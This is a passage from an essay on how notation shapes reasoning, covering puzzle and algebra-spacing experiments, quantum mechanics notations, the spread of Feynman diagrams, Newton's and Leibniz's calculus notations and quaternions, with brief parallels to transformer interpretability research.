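Eighteen undergraduates each played three versions of a game in random order. In one version, the objects were toy oranges on plates, and players had to remember all three rules. Another used rings stacked on poles with the largest on top, so players could not pick up a smaller ring first and had to remember only the other two rules. The third used stacked cups full of coffee. Putting a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee, so players had to remember only to move one cup at a time.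 Before starting, players had to recite the rules they were given without a mistake two times.

Players took longer, made more moves and broke more rules with the oranges than with the coffee. Results for the rings fell in between, but they differed reliably from the oranges only in the number of errors and didn't differ reliably from the coffee. Every error broke a rule that players had to remember, partly because the design made some other rules physically impossible to break. For example, a player can't take a ring from the bottom of a pole.

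The versions may also have led players to different strategies. A good strategy is to get the smallest object into its final place first, which leaves an easy two-object puzzle.

| Version | Rules to remember | Games out of 18 in which the smallest object reached its final place first |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 11 |
| Rings | 2 | 10 |
| Coffee | 1 | 16 |

Zhang and Norman suggest that the coffee prompted players to think of this strategy, because a small cup can't go on top of a larger one. That is plausible, but with only 18 games per version, the difference between 16 and 11 could be due to chance.

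In another of Zhang and Norman's experiments, thirty-six students played versions of the game in which size, position or colour showed how the objects ranked. Zhang and Norman expected colour to be harder than size, because players could see which of two objects was larger but had to memorize that red ranked above green and green above yellow. Colour was slightly harder on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They think memorizing three colours may be too easy to matter. Position worked reliably better than size, even though players could see both, so difficulty doesn't depend only on whether the information is visible.

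Zhang and Norman also report that their hardest version took up to ten times as long as their easiest, after adjusting for the number of moves required. Those versions had different numbers of rules, so they weren't the same problem. But Cheng (2002) cites work by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon in which changing the representation made a formally identical problem more than ten times harder.

### Spacing in equations

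Changing the objects in a puzzle is only loosely similar to changing a notation. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, used ordinary algebra and changed only the layout. They showed 51 undergraduates 240 equations each, mixed with some unrelated ones, and asked whether each equation was always true. Some equations had misleading spacing, like this:

$$w{+}n\quad\times\quad r{+}k\quad=\quad r{+}k\quad\times\quad w{+}n$$

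Multiplication comes before addition, so the equation isn't always true. If $w$, $n$, $r$ and $k$ stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the right side is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. But someone who follows the spacing and adds first gets 3 × 7 on the left and 7 × 3 on the right, and will probably say the equation is true.

In half of the equations, as in this one, adding first would give the wrong answer. In the other half, the answer was the same either way. If odd spacing only made equations harder to read, it should have affected both halves.

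Landy and Goldstone left out seven people who did badly even with normal spacing, though including them didn't change the main conclusions. The remaining 44 were 38.7 percentage points more accurate with helpful spacing than with misleading spacing on equations where the order of operations mattered. The difference was only 2 points on equations where it didn't. With helpful spacing, people got about 94% of the order-dependent equations right, which implies about 55% with misleading spacing, not much better than guessing. All but one of the 44 did worse with misleading spacing.

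This happened even though the instructions included a reminder of the correct order and the computer showed participants after each equation whether they were right. Practice helped, but a 14-point gap remained at the end. Some participants realized that the spacing was affecting them but still couldn't ignore it completely.

People may have taken the gaps for missing brackets. To test this, Landy and Goldstone grouped the letters in other ways, such as putting neighbouring letters of the alphabet on either side of a multiplication or an addition sign. Of 65 people, 36 were more accurate when the neighbours were multiplied, 14 were more accurate when they were added, and 15 did equally well. This effect was much smaller, but people are unlikely to mistake alphabetical order for brackets. In *Proximity and precedence in arithmetic* (2010), they found that the physical size of an expression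 such as 2 + 3 × 4 also influenced the answers people calculated.

The experiments are strong evidence that the appearance of symbols can affect people who know the rules for using them. The size of the main effect is less informative, because the wide gaps were about eight times as large as the narrow ones. Spacing differences in ordinary typesetting are much smaller, and they usually help, since many fonts leave less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign.

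### Notations for quantum mechanics

Physics students provide a more realistic comparison, because they learn several notations for the same quantum mechanics. Suppose that measuring a particle's energy can give either 1 or 4. In Dirac notation, one might write the particle's state as

$$|\psi\rangle = 0.6\,|E_1\rangle + 0.8\,|E_2\rangle$$

Squaring the two coefficients gives the probabilities of the two results, 0.36 and 0.64. The average energy over many measurements is therefore 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.92.

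Students can also write the state as a function of position, $\psi(x)=0.6\,\phi_1(x)+0.8\,\phi_2(x)$, and use the general formula for the average, $\int \psi^*\hat H\psi\,dx$. The integral expands into four integrals, two of which are zero, and also gives 2.92. A third option is to write the state as a column of numbers and multiply it by a matrix.

*Structural features of algebraic quantum notations* (Gire and Price, 2015) proposed four features that distinguish such notations. *Students' metarepresentational competence with matrix notation and Dirac notation in quantum mechanics* (Wawro, Watson and Christensen, 2020) lists them as how far a notation shows important elements as separate units, how much is written explicitly, how compact the notation is, and how well its symbols support calculation. In the example, the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 are separate from the rest of the state, so a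 student can read them off and square them.

Gire and Price analyzed interviews with students who were solving problems and found that the students readily used Dirac notation. According to *Using multiple representations to improve student understanding of quantum states* (2025), they also found that a notation's features guided how students approached a problem. Some students used Dirac notation as a template when working in another notation. A follow-up, *Student use of Quantum Notations* (2019), found that this depended on the question's notation.

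These studies didn't assign notations to students at random, so they can't separate the effect of a notation from what each student already found easy. Wawro and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers at the end of a three-week course. One had found Dirac notation "kind of jarring" at first but had come to prefer it for some problems, though the student knew matrices would work too. That student's choice of notation may reflect the notation itself, the course or personal taste.

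There is better evidence that students don't necessarily benefit from having a convenient notation available. Schermerhorn, Passante and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring student preferences*, looked at exams from three universities. Students were more likely to use matrices or integrals where a simple sum, like the one above, would have been much easier.

*A Framework for Understanding the Impact of Integrating Conceptual and Quantitative Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar problem with a two-part question. In the first part, 67% of students correctly gave the possible energies and their probabilities. Only 39% then calculated the average energy correctly, although they could have done so by multiplying and adding the numbers they had just written down. Most of those who succeeded worked through the whole integral instead. Interviews showed that some students did not know or remember that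 the quantity was an average, which a different notation probably wouldn't have fixed.

Students can also use a notation correctly on one question and incorrectly on another. For *Investigating Student Difficulties with Dirac Notation*, Singh and Marshman (2015) gave written tests to advanced undergraduates and graduate students and interviewed 23 students while they solved problems aloud. Many used Dirac notation inconsistently within a single test, and their accuracy depended on the context.

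### From short tasks to research

Nearly everyone in these studies was a student working on a short problem with a known answer. In Landy and Goldstone's first experiment, correct judgements took an average of about 2.3 seconds. An interpretability researcher may spend months on one network and can redraw the diagram, switch notations or test an idea on the network itself. This gives researchers many more chances to catch a mistake that a notation made more likely. But nobody tells them after each judgement whether they were right. Landy and Goldstone's participants got that feedback and knew the rule, but the spacing still misled them, so expertise and warnings may not fully protect researchers.

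The experiments are least informative about how notation affects the choice of questions, because the experimenters chose the questions. A player who struggled with the oranges couldn't switch to a puzzle that oranges suited better, but researchers can move to problems their notation handles well. To study this effect, an experimenter would have to teach people different notations, let them choose their own problems, and follow them long enough to see whether their choices stayed different.

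## How Feynman diagrams spread and outlived their original use

Historians can follow scientists for decades, much longer than any laboratory study can, and Feynman diagrams are among the notations whose spread they know best. Richard Feynman, an American physicist, introduced these line drawings in 1948 to organize calculations in quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of light and electric charge. Within a few years, physicists were using them mostly to study a different force, for which the original method didn't work.

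Historians call such notations "paper tools" because scientists have to learn to use them, as they would a microscope. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005), the historian David Kaiser argues that theorists spend most of their time calculating rather than contemplating ideas, and that someone has to teach them each new tool.

### What a diagram stands for

According to QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. The simplest diagram has a solid line for each electron and a wavy line between them for a single photon. Each numbered point on the diagram is a place and a time. One electron travels from point 2 to point 6, where it emits the photon, then on to point 4. The other travels from point 1 to point 5, where it absorbs the photon, then on to point 3.

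Every part of the drawing corresponds to a factor in a formula:

| Part of the diagram | Factor |
|---|---|
| Electron line from point 1 to point 5 | $K(5,1)$ |
| Photon line between points 5 and 6 | $\delta_+(s_{56}^2)$ |
| Vertex, where an electron line meets the photon line | $e\gamma_\mu$ |

To get the full formula, one multiplies the factors and adds up the results for every place and time at which the electrons could emit and absorb the photon:

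$$-ie^2\iint K(3,5)\,K(4,6)\,\gamma^a_\mu\gamma^b_\mu\,\delta_+(s_{56}^2)\,K(5,1)\,K(6,2)\,d\tau_5\,d\tau_6$$

Here $e$ is the electron's charge, $s_{56}$ is the separation of points 5 and 6 in space and time, and the matrices $\gamma$ keep track of the spin of electrons $a$ and $b$. Squaring the size of the result gives a fairly good estimate of how likely the electrons are to scatter in this way.

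It's only an estimate because the electrons can also exchange two or more photons. There are nine diagrams for two photons, each with four vertices, so their formulas contain $e^4$ instead of $e^2$. In suitable units, $e^2$ is about 1/137. If nothing else differed, each two-photon diagram would contribute about 0.7% as much as the one-photon diagram, and each three-photon diagram about 0.005%. Physicists can therefore calculate the simplest diagrams and drop the rest, a method they call perturbation theory.

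Perturbation theory is older than the diagrams, but it used to be very hard to carry out. In the mid-1930s, one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted an $e^4$ calculation and ended up with hundreds of terms, many of them several lines long. It was easy to lose a term. Worse, calculations beyond the simplest approximation often gave infinity as the answer.

Feynman's diagrams may have been a way of thinking about the physics from the start, as well as the shorthand for keeping track of such terms that many accounts describe. Wüthrich (2013) argues this in *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise*, based on Feynman's unpublished manuscripts. In 1947 Feynman was looking for a physical picture of an equation he already knew how to write down, and he hoped that slightly changing the picture would get rid of the infinities. Earlier drawings had shown these processes as jumps between energy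 levels, while Feynman's showed particles travelling freely between the points where they emit or absorb a photon.

### Feynman's talk and Dyson's rules

Feynman presented the diagrams at a private meeting of 28 theorists in rural Pennsylvania. He spoke late in the day, after an eight-hour lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had found a way to remove the infinities without diagrams. *Teaching Feynman's Tools* (Kaiser, 2020) lists some of the interruptions. Niels Bohr objected that pictures of particles moving through space and time violated the uncertainty principle. Edward Teller asked about the exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from occupying the same state. Others asked what rules governed the drawings, and Feynman left disappointed.

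Wüthrich blames the theory behind the diagrams more than the diagrams themselves. Feynman described electrons as particles with wave functions, while other theorists had moved on to quantum field theory, in which electrons are disturbances of a field. But this can't explain all of the trouble, because in February 1950, after a version based on field theory was in print, a graduate student and two postdocs found they had reached three different answers to what was supposed to be the same calculation.

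Freeman Dyson, a young physicist who had spent much of 1948 talking to both Feynman and Schwinger, published his version of the diagrams months before Feynman's papers came out, and for years physicists cited Dyson's papers more often. He derived the diagrams from quantum field theory, wrote step-by-step rules for drawing them and turning them into formulas, and proved that Feynman's method was mathematically equivalent to Schwinger's and to a similar one by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga in Japan. The drawings hardly changed, although the lines now stood for quantities from a different theory.

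Equivalent methods can require very different amounts of work, as Larkin and Simon's pulley problem showed. Dyson recalled spending several months and several hundred sheets of paper on a calculation that Feynman could do on a blackboard in half an hour. That comparison overstates the notation's advantage, because Feynman was exceptionally quick and had invented the method.

Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll's 1949 calculation is better evidence, because they were postdocs who had learned the diagrams from Dyson. They calculated a small correction to the strength of the electron's magnetism, which included diagrams with five vertices. Their result was 1.001147, in units where the uncorrected value is 1, and it agreed very well with the experiments of the time. The diagrams made the calculation practicable but didn't prevent mistakes. Eight years later, other physicists found algebraic errors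 that affected the fifth decimal place.

Physicists still use the diagrams for this problem. In a review of Kaiser's book *Drawing Theories Apart*, Merzbacher (2006) mentions a calculation by Toichiro Kinoshita and Makiko Nio that involved 891 diagrams with eight vertices each. A team at Harvard had just measured the same quantity to better than one part in a trillion.

### Who learned the diagrams

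In the autumn of 1948, Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had just increased the number of postdocs in theoretical physics by 60%. A new building wasn't ready, so the theory postdocs shared one large office, where Dyson taught them the diagrams and coordinated group calculations. The postdocs typically stayed for two years, then took jobs elsewhere and taught the diagrams to their own students.

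*Spreading the tools of theory* (Kaiser, Ito and Hall, 2004) traces how the diagrams then spread in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. For the United States, Kaiser counted 114 authors who used Feynman diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. More than four-fifths of the papers with diagrams came from the Princeton postdocs or from students and colleagues they had trained. All but two of the 114 had a known personal link to another user.

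Most first-time users of Feynman diagrams were young. According to Kaiser, 37% were graduate students, 45% were postdocs, and nearly all the rest had finished their doctorates less than seven years earlier. The first textbook on the diagrams did not appear until 1955. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson had taught, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody from the Princeton network was there to help.

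These figures fit the explanation that people learned the diagrams mainly from each other. They also fit the explanation that the Institute picked ambitious young theorists who would have taken up any promising method. The other two countries help distinguish between these explanations because physicists there had much less contact with Dyson and Feynman.

Soviet physicists had no in-person contact with American physicists between about 1948 and 1954. Their journals published no Feynman diagrams until 1952 and only 12 papers with them by the end of 1954. Aleksei Galanin wrote half of those papers. He had been told to learn the method for secret work on the hydrogen bomb and spent a year studying Feynman's and Dyson's papers. Soviet use of the diagrams grew at roughly the same pace as elsewhere only after workshops with American physicists resumed in the mid-1950s.

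In Japan, Tomonaga's group learned about Feynman's diagrams from preprints and news that Hideki Yukawa sent from Princeton. The group was already developing similar diagrams but still needed months of careful study to understand Feynman's. Members then took jobs at other universities, which were expanding rapidly under a 1949 decree from the American occupation authorities, and worked with physicists throughout the country.

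Kaiser calls the Soviet case a "natural experiment", and it suggests that people learn slowly from published instructions without a teacher. But besides limiting conversation, the Cold War put some Soviet theorists on secret work, so journal papers may undercount the people who could use the diagrams. Galanin and the Tokyo group show that people could learn from texts if they had enough time or already knew similar methods.

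Merzbacher's own experience falls in between. After training with Schwinger at Harvard, Merzbacher learned the diagrams from Dyson's lecture notes with colleagues at two universities in North Carolina, without an expert to teach them. This suggests that part of what a newcomer needs is someone to compare answers with, who may not have to come from the original network.

### Diagrams for the nuclear force

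More than half of the diagram papers in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954 were about nuclear particles, including the four earliest after Dyson's and Feynman's own. Fewer than 20% reported calculations like Karplus and Kroll's, which were never the main use of the diagrams.

Nuclear forces are much stronger than electrical ones. Experiments put the nuclear counterpart of 1/137 between 7 and 57. The table shows how large each diagram would be relative to the simplest one if only the number of exchanged particles mattered, using 15 for the nuclear force.

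| Particles exchanged | Electrical force (1/137) | Nuclear force (15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.000053 | 225 |
| 4 | 0.0000004 | 3,375 |

With the electrical force, a physicist who stops after two rows has most of the answer. With the nuclear force, everything left out is larger than everything included. Feynman knew this, and in 1951 warned Enrico Fermi: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons were the particles that physicists thought carried the nuclear force.)

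Physicists kept drawing the diagrams but changed what they used them for. Particle accelerators were producing dozens of unexpected particles, and some physicists used diagrams as a convenient record of which ones took part in which reaction. Others counted the vertices in two diagrams to guess which effect would be larger, even when they couldn't evaluate either diagram. Physicists also added new kinds of line and dropped old conventions. Students at Cornell came to draw diagrams that resembled each other's but differed from those drawn at Columbia or Rochester, because the students' teachers were working on different problems.

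Using diagrams to list possible reactions was sensible, because such a list doesn't depend on a small coupling and nobody had a reliable theory of nuclear forces to use instead. Guessing the size of an effect from its simplest diagram is harder to defend. One physicist compared the urge to use diagrams for nuclear forces to craniometry, the nineteenth-century practice of measuring skulls.

Kaiser thinks the diagrams stayed in circulation because of training and appearance as well as usefulness. Homework often asked students only to draw the right diagram, without turning it into a formula, so they learned that a calculation begins with a drawing. The diagrams also looked like the space-time diagrams that students already knew from relativity, and like photographs of particle tracks. Early textbooks drew the lines at an angle, as if they were paths through space and time, even though the angle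 had no role in the calculations and the textbooks warned readers not to treat the lines as paths.

The homework is fairly direct evidence that teachers passed on the habit. The explanation based on the diagrams' resemblance to photographs is more speculative, since physicists would probably have wanted a compact way to record reactions even without that resemblance.

### Chew's theory and the return of field theory

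In 1961 Geoffrey Chew, a theorist at Berkeley, declared quantum field theory "sterile" for nuclear forces and proposed to replace it with a theory based on the diagrams themselves.

Chew's argument started from the fact that the same diagram can show a different process when turned on its side. In one diagram, two particles called pions exchange a heavier, short-lived particle called the rho, and the exchange attracts them to each other. Turned on its side, the diagram shows two pions merging into a rho, which then breaks up into two pions again. So the rho can carry a force or be a composite of two pions, and in other diagrams it appears as an elementary particle. Chew asked why the equations should separate these roles when the drawings didn't, and concluded that no nuclear particle was more basic than any other.

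This led to a calculation that Chew called a bootstrap. One equation gives the attraction that a rho with mass $m$ and coupling strength $g^2$ produces between two pions, and another gives the mass and coupling of the composite the pions form. If that composite is the rho itself, the same mass and coupling must satisfy both equations. Kaiser reports a solution with a mass of 750 MeV and a coupling of 13, compared with measured values of 740 MeV and 11.

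Chew's work is probably the clearest example in this history of a notation suggesting a question. If the force carrier and the composite had always appeared as unrelated terms in an equation, it would have been strange to ask whether they were the same thing. But Chew may have had other sources for the idea. Kaiser notes that Chew's phrases about particles as equal partners without special status matched Chew's earlier political testimony to the US Senate. Merzbacher thinks Kaiser's book spends far too long on Chew, whose programme didn't achieve what Chew had hoped, though later particle theory profited from it.

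Field theory came back in 1973, when David Gross, David Politzer and Frank Wilczek discovered that the strong force becomes weaker at very short distances in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), a field theory in which particles called gluons bind quarks together. The coupling in high-energy collisions is therefore small enough for perturbation theory, so physicists could finally use Feynman diagrams for the strong force with clear rules.

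The physicists of the 1950s had not been right all along. They had drawn diagrams for protons and mesons, which turned out to be made of quarks, and the small coupling doesn't apply to the forces that hold a proton together. Still, because physicists had kept using the diagrams for 25 years, many people already knew how to calculate with them when a suitable theory arrived. If physicists had followed Feynman's warning strictly, they might have needed longer to take advantage of that theory.

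### Anderson's complaint

The sharpest criticism came from Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who worked on the physics of solids. In his 2000 article "Brainwashed by Feynman?", he complained that young theorists were trying to understand electrons in solids by adding up every possible diagram. In a reply printed in Physics Today's *Renormalized Relations in Condensed Matter* (2001), the mathematical physicist Vincent Rivasseau quotes Anderson as saying that in four decades nobody had even found "the right interaction that way".

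One of Anderson's examples, according to the blog post *Perturbation theory is boring (and misleading)* (2010), was bound states, in which particles stick together. A simple function shows why adding more diagrams may not help with them. Suppose that some quantity depends on the coupling $g$ as

$$f(g)=e^{-1/g}$$

At $g=0.1$, $e^{-1/g}$ is about 0.000045. But every coefficient in its power series, $a_0+a_1g+a_2g^2+\dots$, is zero, so perturbation theory gives 0 however many terms one includes. The binding of electron pairs in a superconductor depends on the attraction between electrons in roughly this way.

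Rivasseau defended the diagrams. He and Margherita Disertori had added them all up to prove that a simplified two-dimensional system of electrons behaves as the standard theory of metals predicts. He also argued that mathematicians could handle the formation of electron pairs. Anderson answered that the proof was compatible with his own results because it held only above a certain temperature. He added that, for realistic forces, the proof did not cover temperatures much below the Fermi temperature, which is tens of thousands of degrees in ordinary metals.

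The two agreed about much of the mathematics, and neither had evidence for the claim about brainwashing. Supporting it would require showing that theorists kept summing diagrams because of their training and not because the other methods were worse. Anderson himself wrote that particle physicists had "long abandoned straightforward diagrams" for a more varied set of techniques, which counts against the claim in their case. The 2010 blog post also calls his title unfair to Feynman, and blames people who were so impressed by the diagrams that they used them where they had no reason to expect them to work.

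### The Parke–Taylor formula

Feynman diagrams can be a poor choice even when perturbation theory works well. When two gluons collide and produce four, the simplest approximation involves 220 diagrams and tens of thousands of integrals. In the mid-1980s, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor calculated the result using many clever tricks and one of the most powerful supercomputers of the time. They then found they could write it in three simple terms, as *Beyond diagrams* recounts.

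In 1986 they proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes whether it spins one way or the other around its direction of motion. By convention, physicists label all the gluons as if they were leaving the collision. If all the helicities are plus, or all but one, the simplest approximation gives zero. If gluons 1 and 2 are minus and the rest are plus, then for gluons in a given order it gives, up to a constant,

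$$A(1^-,2^-,3^+,\dots,n^+)=\frac{\langle 12\rangle^4}{\langle 12\rangle\langle 23\rangle\cdots\langle n1\rangle}$$

where $\langle ij\rangle$ is a number calculated from the momenta of gluons $i$ and $j$. For six gluons, there are six factors below the line. A seventh gluon adds only one more, while the number of diagrams grows enormously. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved the formula two years later.

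Physics Today's *Lovely as a tree amplitude* explains where the extra length comes from. The usual formulas describe each gluon's helicity with four numbers, which is more than necessary. The theory's symmetries guarantee that the surplus doesn't affect the final answer, but it appears in every diagram. A physicist who looked at the diagrams one at a time would see hundreds of complicated expressions and no sign that they add up to something simple.

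Since then, physicists have developed methods that largely avoid this detour. Some build the result for many gluons out of results for fewer, starting with three. Others cut more complicated processes into simpler pieces whose formulas are already known. One of the newer methods still uses drawings that look like Feynman diagrams, but with a whole Parke–Taylor formula at each vertex.

The notation can account for at most 13 of the 38 years between Feynman's talk and the formula, because nobody had a sound theory of gluons until 1973. There was also little demand for six-gluon results before particle colliders made them useful. Parke and Taylor reached their formula by working through the diagrams, which made the pattern hard to see but gave them a correct answer to simplify.

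### Parallels with interpretability

The closest parallel is mathematical, since path expansion in a transformer, like a set of Feynman diagrams, turns one quantity into a sum with a term for each possible route. In QED, physicists know in advance that the complicated terms will be small because the coupling constant is about 1/137. Interpretability researchers have no such number. Elhage and colleagues found by measurement that paths through two heads mattered little in their two-layer model, but the result may not hold for a model with 96 layers. The complicated terms could matter much more in a large transformer, as they do in calculations of the nuclear force.

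The diagrams' spread also resembles the way newcomers learn interpretability through training programmes and mentors. But personal teaching is probably less essential now, because a beginner can download a model, run someone else's code and check whether the numbers match, while the three young physicists in 1950 could only write letters to each other. Nobody seems to have tested this the way Kaiser did for physics. One could collect every early paper that uses the term "residual stream" and count how many of their authors had already worked with someone who used it.

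Physicists at Cornell and Rochester drew different Feynman diagrams for different purposes, and interpretability researchers have similarly come to use "circuit" in at least four ways. In both fields, this flexibility helped people work on new problems but made results harder to compare.

The Parke–Taylor formula is a less reliable guide for interpretability. A better notation may not reduce the 331 million virtual weights of a tiny language model to a few lines, although Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that their choice of description is part of the problem. Gluon formulas become short because symmetries of the theory force most of the complexity to cancel. Transformers have symmetries too, such as rotations of the residual stream, but removing that redundancy still leaves everything the model learned from its training text, and there may be no short way to write that down.

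Another difference is that electrons don't change, so Kinoshita and Nio could apply Dyson's rules to the same particle that Karplus and Kroll had studied more than half a century before. AI companies redesign their models every few years for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and some have already dropped the plain running sum. A notation for transformers could therefore stay in use for a much shorter time than Feynman diagrams have, even if nobody comes up with a better one.

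## Calculus and vector notation in mathematics and physics

Sometimes a field has two workable notations for the same subject, and its members have to choose. In the 1810s, a group of students at Cambridge campaigned to replace Isaac Newton's notation for calculus with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's. In the 1890s, physicists had to choose between modern vectors and an older system called quaternions. Most people switched in both cases, so historians can ask how the old notation had limited them and what they lost by abandoning it.

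### Newton's dots and Leibniz's fractions

Calculus studies how quickly quantities change. Newton pictured quantities changing over time and wrote $\dot x$ for the fluxion of $x$, his term for its rate of change. Leibniz wrote $dx$ for a tiny change in $x$, and $dy/dx$ for the ratio of the tiny change in $y$ to the tiny change in $x$.

Suppose $y=u^2$ and $u=3x+1$, and one wants to know how fast $y$ changes with $x$ when $x=1$. The chain rule in Leibniz's notation is

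$$\frac{dy}{dx}=\frac{dy}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{dx}=2u\cdot 3$$

At $x=1$, $u$ is 4, so the answer is 8 × 3 = 24. The two copies of $du$ seem to cancel, as they would in ordinary fractions, so a student who has forgotten the rule can almost guess it.

Newton's notation gives the same answer in about the same space. Here $\dot y=2u\dot u$ and $\dot u=3\dot x$, so $\dot y=6u\dot x=24\dot x$. But a dot always refers to time, so the reader has to divide by $\dot x$ to get the rate at which $y$ changes with $x$. Leibniz's $dy/dx$ shows both variables. His $d$ can also stand for an operation apart from any particular quantity. Charles Babbage, one of the Cambridge students, later complained that theorems about such operations were almost impossible to write with dots.

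The resemblance to fractions can also mislead. Multiplied out, $y$ is $9x^2+6x+1$, so its second derivative with respect to $x$ is 18. Someone who guesses a rule for second derivatives by cancelling would write

$$\frac{d^2y}{du^2}\cdot\frac{d^2u}{dx^2}=2\cdot 0=0$$

which is wrong.

### How Leibniz's notation reached Cambridge

Babbage could already use either notation when he came to Cambridge in 1810, according to a memoir excerpted by The Net Advance of Physics. He had learned Leibniz's from a book by Robert Woodhouse, a Cambridge mathematician who had recommended the notation in 1803. Merz (1906) quotes Babbage's account of asking a teacher there a mathematical question. The teacher replied that it wouldn't come up in the Senate House, where students sat their examinations, and advised Babbage to work on the earlier parts of the course.

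Babbage, John Herschel, George Peacock and a few others then founded the Analytical Society, in 1811 or 1812 (historians disagree about the date). Fisch (1999), in *The Making of Peacock’s Treatise on Algebra*, retells Babbage's story that the society began as a joke. People in Cambridge were arguing over whether to distribute Bibles with or without explanatory notes. Babbage drafted a parody proposing a society to translate a French calculus textbook by Silvestre Lacroix. In it, he declared the book too perfect to need any comment and condemned "the heresy of Dots".

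Fisch argues that the founders also had a serious plan. They knew research papers wouldn't be enough to change mathematics at Cambridge. They needed to change the examinations, and for that students had to have a suitable textbook in English. They were largely right. *Mathematical analysis and physical astronomy in Great Britain and Ireland, 1790-1831* (Craik, 2016) reports that the society's volume of research papers, published in 1813, had almost no effect. The translation of Lacroix, published in 1816, was far more influential. Peacock thought the book needed more than a hundred pages of notes.

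Rouse Ball (1908), in *The Introduction of Analysis into England*, dates the first use of Leibniz's notation in the university examinations to 1817. The notation appeared again in 1819 and was well established after 1820. According to the Linda Hall Library, Peacock, one of the examiners, used only Leibniz's notation, so a student who didn't know it had no chance. William Whewell did the same when he took over as examiner. A high place in these examinations almost guaranteed a college fellowship, so ambitious students had a strong reason to learn the new symbols, and private tutors to teach them.

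According to Craik, the rest of the syllabus remained old-fashioned until the mid-1820s, several years after the new symbols appeared in the examinations.

### Whether the dots held British mathematics back

Babbage joked that the Analytical Society stood for "pure d-ism" against the "dot-age" of the university. Many later historians similarly held that British mathematics declined in the eighteenth century because mathematicians there stayed loyal to Newton's dots and geometrical methods while others moved ahead with Leibniz's. Guicciardini (2007), in *La época del punto*, traces this view to reformers such as the society's members, who had an obvious reason to describe the past as bleak.

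The problem they described was real, however. In 1808 the Scottish mathematician John Playfair reviewed Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Mécanique céleste*, the leading work on the motions of the planets, and guessed that barely a dozen people in Britain could read it with any ease. The abstract of a 2024 talk, *Reconsidering the “decline of 18C British mathematics”*, quotes its seminar's organizers as saying that historians have heavily qualified, if not debunked, the idea of a decline. Craik still finds strong evidence that the decline was real at the level of research.

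As Guicciardini points out, Playfair wrote in the same review that a well-read British mathematician might get stuck on the first page of Leonhard Euler because Euler took for granted methods that no British book taught. Playfair thought a reader used to the dots could easily overcome the difference in notation.

The dates also make it hard to blame notation alone for the split between British and Continental mathematicians, because the two notations coexisted for decades before the communities lost touch. A book review from the Mathematical Association of America endorses Guicciardini's finding that until about 1740 mathematicians on both sides could easily read each other's work and translate dots into $d$'s. British results such as Taylor's expansion, which approximates a function by a sum of powers, became part of a mathematician's education on the Continent. Guicciardini's *The Reception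 of Newton’s Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe* gives this and other examples as evidence that the British were not isolated throughout the century.

Newton and Leibniz mainly used calculus to study curves. Around 1740, Euler and a small group of others began to study functions, meaning formulas considered in their own right, including those with several variables. This led them to partial differential equations, which describe things like a vibrating string, whose height depends on both position and time.

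The dots may have been a bigger handicap for these new problems than for the old ones. Take $f=x^2y$ at $x=3$ and $y=2$. With dots,

$$\dot f=2xy\,\dot x+x^2\,\dot y=12\dot x+9\dot y$$

The 12 is how fast $f$ changes if only $x$ varies, and the 9 is how fast it changes if only $y$ does. Modern notation has a separate symbol for each, $\partial f/\partial x$ and $\partial f/\partial y$, while Newton's dot notation has none. But Leibniz's notation also needed extending to cover this case, and British mathematicians could have extended theirs. Playfair already had a name for these rates, "partial fluxions".

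Differences between institutions explain more. The academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg paid mathematicians to do research, while the Royal Society in London paid its fellows nothing. The botanist Joseph Banks, its president for four decades, forced out the mathematician Charles Hutton as one of its secretaries. Cambridge taught mathematics mainly to train students' minds. James Ivory, one of the best British mathematicians of the time, ran a flax-spinning mill before getting a teaching post. War with France also interrupted visits and the trade in books.

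According to Craik's account of Ireland and Scotland, Trinity College Dublin taught no calculus at all for a long time, so it had no loyalty to dots, but its standards were still low. Around 1812 it went straight to the Continental version. In Scotland, several mathematicians had studied French work well before the Analytical Society existed. Yet research flourished first in Cambridge and Dublin, which Craik attributes to their having posts for their best graduates when Scottish universities had very few. So mathematics could be weak without the dots, and knowing the Continental methods wasn't enough to produce flourishing research. Three universities or groups of universities are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways, but the pattern fits the explanation based on institutions much better than the one based on notation.

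Rouse Ball's version of the familiar claim is more moderate. He thought the harm came from using dots exclusively, since Laplace and Joseph-Louis Lagrange used both notations. That seems plausible, because someone who knew only dots would have needed extra effort to read Euler, but this effort was probably a small part of the problem. The later revival doesn't show how much the notation mattered, because students got Leibniz's notation together with new textbooks, new topics and eventually more jobs.

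### Quaternions and the two products inside them

The argument over vectors began with a search for a new kind of number. Complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, let mathematicians multiply points in a plane. William Rowan Hamilton, an Irish mathematician, spent thirteen years looking for something similar in three dimensions, and in 1843 discovered that it took four numbers instead of three. He called the result a quaternion and wrote it as $a+xi+yj+zk$, with the rules

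$$i^2=j^2=k^2=-1,\qquad ij=k,\quad jk=i,\quad ki=j$$

Reversing the order of two different letters changes the sign, so $ji=-k$.

If $a$ is zero, the quaternion is a pure vector, an arrow in ordinary space. Multiplying two of these gives

$$(i+2j)(3i+4j)=3i^2+4ij+6ji+8j^2=-3+4k-6k-8=-11-2k$$

The answer has two parts, and modern students learn each as a separate product. The dot product of the two vectors is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, and it appears here with a minus sign. It measures how far the vectors point the same way. The cross product is $-2k$, a vector at right angles to both, whose length is the area of the parallelogram they form. For any two pure vectors,

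$$ab=-\,a\cdot b+a\times b$$

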